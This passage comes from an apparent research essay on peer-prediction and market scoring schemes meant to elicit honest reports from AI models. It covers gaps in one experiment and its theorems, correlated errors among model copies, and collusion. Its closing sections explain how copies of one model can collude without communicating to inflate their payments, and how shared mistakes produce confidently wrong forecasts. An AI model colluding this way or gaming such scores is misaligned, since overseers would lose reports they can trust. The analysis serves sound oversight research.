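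However, the training experiment used a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model could not try out answers and discover which ones raised its score without being true. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of what a model would do if it trained against the score for a long time.

The theory has similar gaps. One theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score, but it assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs. A second theorem allows different priors if they are drawn independently from one population and there are enough participants and experts. Suppose one answer can change the probability of another by at most a factor of e (about 2.7), and any two models' probabilities for an answer differ by at most that factor. For a four-option question, the formula then requires about 1,500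 participants and as many experts to be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four copies of one Llama model as participants.

### Shared errors and collusion

Models trained on much the same text, or copies of a single model, will often make the same mistakes. This violates the conditional independence assumption, and ignoring the violation can have severe consequences.

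Suppose the ten forecasters in the earlier market, where each has a test that is right 70% of the time, are copies of one model and have all run the same test. The result is "safe". If each treats the earlier reports as independent evidence, the odds are multiplied by 7/3 ten times, and the market ends at 0.9998. The right probability is 0.70, so three in ten of these nearly certain forecasts are wrong.

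Forecasters who knew they had run the same test would stop at a price of 0.70. But copies of a model may not know how much their information overlaps, and they won't learn this from the payments, because the reference forecaster makes the same mistake. With k = 6 as before, the sponsor scores the first four to report, and all four earn money for moving the price toward 0.9998 even when the plan is unsafe.

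A forecaster can score badly even when it knows more than the others. Suppose the shared belief is 0.95, and one model has noticed something the others missed and believes 0.20. If the later forecasters discount its report and the last one reports 0.95, that model loses 1.34. The scheme then penalizes the knowledge an overseer would most want, because the other models can't distinguish a truth that only one model can see from an error.

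Collusion can have a similar effect without any shared mistake. The two bridge inspectors, for example, could collude under the payment that Qiu and colleagues use. Given the probabilities above, each inspector finds cracks one time in three, and honest inspectors earn 0.25 on average. If both always say "cracks" and the expert goes on using the old probabilities, each earns ln(0.8/0.333), or 0.88. An expert that learned from their reports would soon expect "cracks" every time, and the payment would fall to zero. The guarantee therefore depends on the expert continuing to learn from the participants' reports, which an expert with no further training, like the small one in the experiment, can't do.

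Sponsors have tried to prevent collusion among people by matching players at random and banning obvious words, as the image-labeling game did. These measures make it hard for players to coordinate, but copies of one model can coordinate without communicating, since each can work out what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. Using models from different developers would help to the extent that their mistakes differ. An overseer can measure how much their mistakes differ on questions with known answers, but she would have to assume that the same is true of questions that never resolve.
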